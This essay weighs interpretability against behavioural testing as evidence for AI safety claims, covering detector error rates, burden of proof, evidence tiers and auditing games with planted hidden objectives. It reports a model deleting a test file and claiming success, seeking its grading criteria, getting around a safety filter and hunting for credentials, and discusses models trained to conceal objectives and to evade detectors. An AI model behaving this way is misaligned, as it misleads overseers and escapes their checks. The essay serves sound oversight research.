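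One proposal is to remove everything in a model that researchers can't explain and run what is left. If the reduced model still works well, nobody needs to worry about deception in the part they removed. But this works only if researchers understand the part they keep. For example, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can reconstruct an activation using the exact strengths of its entries, which carry more information than the entries' written descriptions. Reduced models have also been much weaker than the originals.

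An episode from the training of Mythos Preview shows that one tool can miss what another detects. The model had instructions to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The model never mentioned grading in its text, but the verbalizer's output referred to a grader on about 10% of the tokens, in phrases such as "worry about 'penalized for deleting tests'". Anthropic found no active SAE feature for awareness of a grader.

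Anthropic trusted the verbalizer and suggested that the SAE may have been too small to learn the feature. That is plausible, but a developer who explains a missed feature this way can't also rely on the SAE's failure to find a feature as evidence that it is absent.

### Rigour for both kinds of evidence

The argument that only interpretability can make advanced AI safe is an isolated demand for rigour, because it holds behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability doesn't have to meet. Its proponents reject behavioural tests because a deceptive model could tell testers what they want to hear. They rely on interpretability because the model would struggle to fake its own internal computations, even though interpretability tools can miss deception too.

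Critics of interpretability can make the same mistake in reverse by rejecting a deception probe because its premises are unproven, but accepting a clean behavioural audit. The audit also rests on an unproven premise, that the model would behave the same way outside the test. In peralice's experiment, a single sentence was enough to make that premise false. Anyone who asks a developer to prove that models store deception as a direction should also ask for evidence that good behaviour in tests carries over to real use.

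Potts still seems right to rely for now on teams that try to make a model misbehave, because when such a team succeeds, others can see what the model did without accepting any theory of its internals. A finding in the activations may fail to convince outsiders even when it is correct. But Potts expects behavioural tests to fail eventually, as the stakes rise and situations become more adversarial. He wants interpretability to strengthen the tests now and to provide other strategies by then. Fable 5.2's reaction to one added sentence suggests that behavioural tests have already become less reliable.

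Two imperfect tests are most useful together if they fail for different reasons. Suppose a developer uses the original detector, which catches 60% of hidden objectives, and a behavioural test with the same error rates. If their errors are independent, a clean result from the first test lowers the chance of a hidden objective from 5% to 2.3%, and a clean result from the second lowers it to 1.0%. If both tests miss exactly the same models, the second clean result adds no evidence of safety.

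Internal evidence can be valuable even if it is no more accurate than a behavioural test, provided the two make different errors. The developer has to show that they do. A probe trained on transcripts of models misbehaving in tests may miss the same misbehaviour that the tests miss, and counting both results as independent evidence would then make the model look safer than the evidence allows.

### Investigating, retraining and releasing

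A developer can use evidence from a model's internals to start an investigation, change how it trains the model, or declare the model safe. These uses need different standards of proof.

An internal signal needs little evidence behind it to justify starting an investigation, because a mistake usually wastes only some reading time. During the training of Mythos Preview, Anthropic flagged transcripts in which SAE features for concepts such as deception were unusually active, at a level that only about 1% of ordinary transcripts reach. An automated process then grouped them and removed those in which the model was merely reading about the concept or writing fiction about it, and people reviewed the most worrying. A feature labelled "strategic manipulation" led them to an episode in which the model searched the file system for its grading criteria and found them. Anyone can confirm this by reading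 the transcript, whatever the feature represents, so the lack of proof for the linear representation hypothesis is not a reason to leave such a transcript unread.

Claims about what an investigation found need strong evidence, even if starting the investigation required little. In its summary, Anthropic states that features for concealment and manipulation indicate that earlier versions of the model "were aware their actions were deceptive". It is more careful in its detailed analysis of another case. After a safety filter blocked a command, the model tried to get the same effect another way, and features for secrecy and policy violations became active. But the verbalizer's output described the workaround as legitimate, and Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the act of getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong. The active features were enough reason to examine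 both cases, but they don't by themselves show what a model knew.

A proposal to change a model's training needs causal evidence, because a feature's label can suggest the wrong remedy. In another episode, Mythos Preview searched a running program's memory for passwords and other credentials while a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active. When researchers weakened the feature, the model went back to ordinary methods. Strengthening it considerably also reduced the searching, because the model more often refused to continue and called the task unsafe. In some other settings, a moderate increase made misbehaviour more common, while larger increases led mostly to refusals. Training a model to suppress this feature might therefore make it less inclined to misbehave, less likely to refuse unsafe tasks, or both.

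The effects of emotion vectors were no easier to predict. Adding vectors for feeling peaceful or relaxed made the model think less before acting and take more destructive actions, while vectors for frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. A developer that wants to change its training based on an internal finding should therefore test interventions in both directions and at several strengths, then check the retrained model's behaviour.

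Developers sometimes don't need a theory of what a feature represents. A feature for guilt drew attention to an episode in which the model emptied files because a bug had left it without the tool for deleting them. Developers can fix such a bug once they have confirmed it, even if the feature has nothing to do with guilt. Anthropic also traced some bad behaviour to particular training data by searching for key phrases, after finding it hard to explain the effects of training from the model's internals.

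Training directly against the detector is riskier. If developers penalise a model whenever a deception feature is active, the model may become less deceptive, or it may learn to deceive without activating the feature. In the second case, a detector that used to catch 60% of hidden objectives might now catch 20%, and the drop in alarms would look like progress. Anthropic says it sometimes fixed training problems its monitoring had found but never used feature activations as a direct training signal. A developer that does train on feature activations should have another way to detect the problem that played no part in training.

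Declaring a model safe requires the most evidence. If the prior chance of a hidden objective is 5% and the false alarm rate is 10%, the detector from the start of this section has to catch about 83% of hidden objectives before a clean result brings the chance of one below 1%. To bring it below 0.1%, the detector has to catch more than 98%. To be 95% confident that the detector meets this higher threshold, a developer would have to test it on about 175 models known to have hidden objectives, without a single miss. The hidden objectives in those models would also have to resemble any that the new model might have.

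No developer has shown that a detector of hidden objectives meets this standard, so for now a clean internal result can only support a safety claim that rests mainly on other evidence. The developer should state how often its method catches the problem, in which situations it measured this, and how much the conclusion would change without the internal evidence. If the developer can't give a detection rate, a critic only has to point that out, not prove that the method fails, and the clean result shouldn't count towards releasing the model.

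## Who can supply the evidence, and rules for judging it

A developer can measure how often its detector fails because it has access to the model's internals, which most of its critics lack. Customers of a closed model can send it text and read its replies but can't download its weights, record its activations or search its training data. An outsider who suspected that Anthropic's activation verbalizer describes any dramatic conversation as a test could specify the right null control but couldn't run it.

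### The cost of checking

Even when a model is open, money can be an obstacle. Potts estimated the cost of retraining Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for its Gemma models. Google reported that the training took over 20% as much computing as GPT-3, which needed 3.14 × 10²³ operations, so the SAEs needed about 6.3 × 10²². A suitable chip can do 2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at best and about half that in practice, so one chip would need 6.3 × 10⁸ seconds, or 175,000 hours. At rental prices of $1.20 to $2.00 an hour, that would cost $210,000 to $350,000. This excludes the cost of running Gemma to produce the activations and of storing about 20 million gigabytes of them. Potts also thinks Google used a higher numerical precision than the estimate assumes, which would raise the cost.

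Many useful tests are far cheaper. Potts's group built AxBench in a few months on a small budget, and some tests don't even need a model's weights. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) look for the cause of a model's odd behaviour by editing the prompt and sampling new replies. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B said in 26 of 30 replies that a function called randomNum returned numbers from 2 to 9, when the true range was 2 to 11. After the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in one of 30 replies. An AI agent runs a whole investigation like this for $1 to $2.

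Anyone who can use a closed model can run such experiments. They show what triggers a behaviour, but not whether a direction in the model's activations represents deception. Outsiders can therefore check a developer's claims about behaviour much more easily than its claims about internals.

### Moving the burden to whoever holds the evidence

Courts sometimes excuse a party from proving facts that only its opponent knows. The parents in *Schaffer* asked for this exception because a school district knows far more about its own programmes than parents do. The Supreme Court refused, partly because the law already reduced this imbalance by giving parents the right to see the school's records and get an independent expert evaluation, and by making the district explain its decisions. When one side holds the evidence, a fair rule can either move the burden to that side or give the other side access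 to it.

Moving the burden of proof to a developer that publishes findings about a closed model changes nothing if claimants must prove their claims anyway. It matters if researchers may keep an assumption until a critic shows that it misleads them. That rule is reasonable for open models, because outsiders can run the tests. Outsiders can't do this on a closed model, so the rule would protect false claims as well as true ones. Once a critic has named a relevant control, the developer should run it, let someone independent run it, or have the point decided against it.

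If developers had to answer every critic, they might publish less, which would leave outsiders worse off. This duty should therefore depend on how a developer uses a finding. A company that only publishes a curious result could leave a critic's question unanswered, and readers would trust the result less. It would have to answer, however, if it cited the result as a reason to release a model. Security may justify keeping the weights secret, but it rarely justifies refusing to run a control experiment and report the outcome.

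### Grades, checklists and continuous review

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, June 2026) calls for shared rules for judging evidence. It cites two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third paper later found both partly right, but the first two had used methods whose results could not be compared directly.

One example in the proposal grades circuits by minimality, meaning how few unnecessary parts a circuit contains. A program estimates a score from evidence such as how much performance drops when researchers remove each connection. Cut-offs from 0.95 down to 0.60 convert the score into a grade from A to E, but the proposal doesn't explain why an A should start at 0.95. A high grade is also weak evidence that the explanation is true, because a small circuit can still be described wrongly.

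Their checklist for claims about minimal circuits is more useful. Its ten items include whether the authors show that the circuit is necessary and sufficient, test it on new data, intervene on it, compare it with null controls and repeat the search with other random seeds. An AI model reads the written explanation and marks the items that the explanation supports. A sample explanation of a circuit for completing sentences with names passed eight items and failed the ones on random seeds and on what happens when two components seem equally dispensable.

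The program checks only what the authors wrote, so a badly run control could still pass. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes a stricter tool, MechEvalAgent, which also tries to reproduce the results. It checks whether the conclusions match the evidence and whether they hold beyond the original setting. Researchers have applied it to 30 pieces of research by people and AI agents. A tool like this can't help with a closed model unless the developer runs it or gives an auditor access.

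Lan and colleagues also want review to continue after publication, on a platform where researchers post critiques, failed replications and results too small for a paper. The platform would link each claim to its assumptions, so that if someone refuted an assumption, every claim that relied on it would get a warning. Such warnings could have helped when researchers kept using the belief that single neurons are unreadable after the evidence for it had weakened. But the platform depends on active users, which it doesn't have yet.

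### Five tiers of evidence

Mechanistic Validity, an online framework whose taxonomy dates from May 2026, sorts claims into five tiers. A claim has to meet every condition of one tier before moving to the next. The framework avoids numerical scores because they would look more precise than the evidence allows.

| Tier | Main evidence required, in addition to the tier above it in this table |
|---|---|
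| 1. Proposed | A defined concept, a prediction that could fail, and at least one measurement |
| 2. Causally suggestive | Removing the mechanism changes the behaviour clearly more than removing random parts of the same size |
| 3. Mechanistically supported | The mechanism is enough to produce the behaviour, has much less effect on other behaviours, and gives consistent results |
| 4. Triangulated | Methods with different assumptions agree, and the result holds for new kinds of prompts or another model size |
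| 5. Validated within scope | The function of every part is known, a new numerical prediction has come true, and tests show where the mechanism stops working |

A claim's weakest kind of evidence sets its tier, so excellent experiments can't make up for an unreliable measurement. A claim falls outside the tiers if it is "underdetermined", meaning rival explanations fit the evidence about equally well, or "disconfirmed", meaning the evidence contradicts it. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* puts most published circuits in tier 2. Its main example for tier 5 is the small network that does modular addition.

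Claims can also be downgraded. GPT-2's circuit for completing sentences with names seemed sufficient when researchers ablated the rest of the network by setting it to average values. When they used values from other inputs instead, the circuit recovered less than half of the behaviour. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 3* therefore makes the ablation method part of the claim.

### The deception direction in the five tiers

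A team whose probe separates honest from deceptive transcripts has a tier 1 claim. To reach tier 2, it has to show that removing the probe's direction changes the model's behaviour more than removing random directions does. The features that Tiwari and colleagues found for a truth probe would probably reach tier 2, since removing them changed far more answers than removing random features did.

For tier 3, the team would have to show that adding the direction makes an honest model deceive, and that removing it leaves role-play and ordinary tasks largely intact. Tiwari and colleagues' features would probably fail this test, because removing them mostly pushed the model towards answering "False". For tier 4, the team would need methods that don't share a weakness. A probe and an SAE would not be enough, because using either one means assuming that deception is represented as a direction.

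If directions fitted to scrambled labels changed behaviour just as much, the claim should return to tier 1. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 2* requires this when a random control has the same effect, and the same reasoning applies to scrambled labels. If "role-play" explained the results as well as "deception" did, the claim would be underdetermined. If the direction tracked role-play in new cases that separated the two, the claim would be disconfirmed.

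This exercise shows two weaknesses in the scheme. Tier 2 requires only a random control, but in Eftekharizadeh's experiment the effect passed a comparison with random directions and failed one with scrambled labels. The tiers also don't specify how much evidence a given decision needs. A tier 1 claim can be a good reason to read a transcript, but even a tier 3 claim may be too weak to justify a release. The scheme does at least make doubts about labels hard to ignore. If nobody can say which transcripts contain strategic deception, the measurement is unreliable and the claim stays in tier 1, even if the ablation has a large effect.

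Other proposals try to limit luck and selective reporting. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend evaluating a method in five ways and reporting all five results. One test is whether people predict a model's behaviour better with the explanation than without it. They admit that the full protocol takes a lot of resources and that its pass marks may be arbitrary. Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, wants researchers to register a prediction before generating the test data. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) offers statistics that stay valid even if researchers keep adding interventions until the evidence is strong enough. Such rules make it harder to report only lucky results, but a registered and precisely measured effect may still have nothing to do with deception.

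### Whether the decision-maker understands the evidence

A careful verdict does little good if the person who approves a release misunderstands it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, published in August 2026, proposes that decision-makers write down what they understand and let others test that understanding. They would have to understand the argument for safety, the system and its setting, the decision itself, and why they are making this decision rather than another. They should be able to explain each of these, reason about it, predict how it would change with circumstances, challenge it and revise it. A tester might give them a plausible but flawed argument written by an AI model and see whether they notice the flaw.

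Nobody can master every detail, so decision-makers may rely on experts if they explain why the experts deserve their trust, list what they themselves don't understand, and say whether the decision depends on it. For example, an executive who would release the model even without the deception probe doesn't need to know how the probe works. But if the release depends on the probe finding nothing, the executive should know that this result assumes the model stores deception as a direction in its activations.

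The people who devised the method tried it on a fictional robotics company's decision about whether to let an AI agent write its product code, and on the argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They designed tests of understanding but have not yet given them to any decision-maker. They also note that customers would benefit from a safety case for the AI model itself, which frontier developers currently don't supply. So customers who want to build on a developer's evidence face much the same problem as critics who want to check it.

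### Tests with a known answer

A critic and a team can argue indefinitely about what a direction represents if neither knows the answer. Researchers can avoid this by building models whose mechanisms they know, then counting how often a method finds them. Tracr turns a written program into a transformer, so the transformer's mechanism is known exactly. InterpBench contains 86 partly artificial transformers with known circuits. If a method can't recover mechanisms like these, its users need a good reason to trust it on a commercial model.

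Such networks are simple, however, and a safety team is more interested in hidden goals. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that rated its answers, and to hide this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Their tools included SAEs and a search of the training data. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. The team that failed was the only one limited to sending text to the model. This fits the complaint that outsiders start at a disadvantage, though one failure can't show how much access matters.

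The experiment included no harmless models, so it couldn't measure false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) added harmless decoys. Its investigators raised several false alarms and classified only one of five models correctly, then two of five with more tools.

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI investigator so they could repeat the test many times. They gave versions of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests or flattering users. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess, which produced 56 models. The investigator studied each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run.

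With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a helper model write varied openings for the target to continue as plain text. Tools that read or change activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and with the weaker method for preventing confession, but reduced it by almost four percentage points on average on models trained with the stronger method. In one case, the investigator found a bias against AI regulation in eight of 16 runs with an SAE, compared with one run without it. With either of two tools that didn't use activations, it found the bias in 15 runs.

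These rates can't serve as the error rates a release decision needs. A run counted as successful if any of the ten guesses was right, so the investigator could be wrong nine times and still succeed. The test also included no harmless models. With only 56 models, even a detector that caught them all could, at 95% confidence, miss about 5% of such models, and the 56 share only 14 behaviours.

### Whether planted cases are too easy

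Critics can object that a planted behaviour is easier to find than one that arises naturally. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models that had been given extra training for one narrow purpose. They compared each model's activations with those of the original model on unrelated text, and could often tell what the extra training had been about. They concluded that the traces left by such training are artificially strong, and recommended mixing plenty of unrelated data into it.

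Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the method used to train a behaviour into a model affects how easy it is to detect. They made 61 small models, each with one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Some models were still much easier to interpret than others. The quirk was often harder to find when the researchers had worked it into the model's normal training instead of adding it afterwards. A detection rate therefore depends on how the behaviour was planted as well as on the detector.

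Karvonen and colleagues tested natural behaviours. They asked an AI model to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change another model's behaviour, then ran the edit to check. Access to any of three tools for reading activations, including SAEs, did not improve the predictions. The researchers think this is because the cause of a natural behaviour is usually already in the prompt, like the names "max" and "min", so it doesn't stand out. They contrast this with a model trained to keep a word secret, which may have that word active when nothing in the conversation mentions it, and this is easy to spot. One tool's descriptions almost always mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but they said that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

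This counts against the tools, but it doesn't settle how well they find hidden goals. The test covered only behaviours whose causes can be found by editing the prompt, and it did not let the predictor intervene on activations. Planted cases can also be harder than natural ones. The investigator in *AuditBench* succeeded in only 22.2% of runs on the most difficult type of model, which had been trained not to confess, and a model with a natural bias may not have had such training.

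Failure on planted cases should therefore count for more than success. If a deception probe misses objectives that leave unusually clear traces, the developer has little reason to trust a clean result on a natural model. A probe that finds them all has passed only a first test. In the fairest version, the critic would plant the objectives using several training methods and include some harmless models, and the team would search without knowing which models were which. Both sides would then find it hard to dismiss the result, and the critic would not need access to the closed model.

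### What anyone has adopted

Planted tests have gone furthest in practice. Anthropic has run them, and its risk assessment for Mythos Preview reports one in which its audit missed a deliberately flawed model. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, ran the experiment with harmless decoys. The models in *AuditBench* are public, so outsiders can test their own methods on them. But these are research exercises, and no regulator requires a detector to pass such a test before a developer may cite the detector as evidence.

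The rules for judging claims have had little use so far. The June 2026 proposal has a small checking program but no community of reviewers. Mechanistic Validity assigns tiers to published findings but doesn't report that any journal, conference or laboratory uses the tiers. The August 2026 method has been tried only twice, and Lin and Liu's disclosure rule is still a proposal.

Existing regulation, as Lan and colleagues describe it, requires companies to explain what their systems do but leaves the method open. The EU's AI Act calls for high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output. In 2023, the U.S. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders that when they refuse credit because of someone's spending, they must name the specific behaviour that led to the refusal, not just a general reason. Neither rule requires evidence from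 activations, but the lending rule puts the duty to explain on the company that has the model rather than on the applicant.
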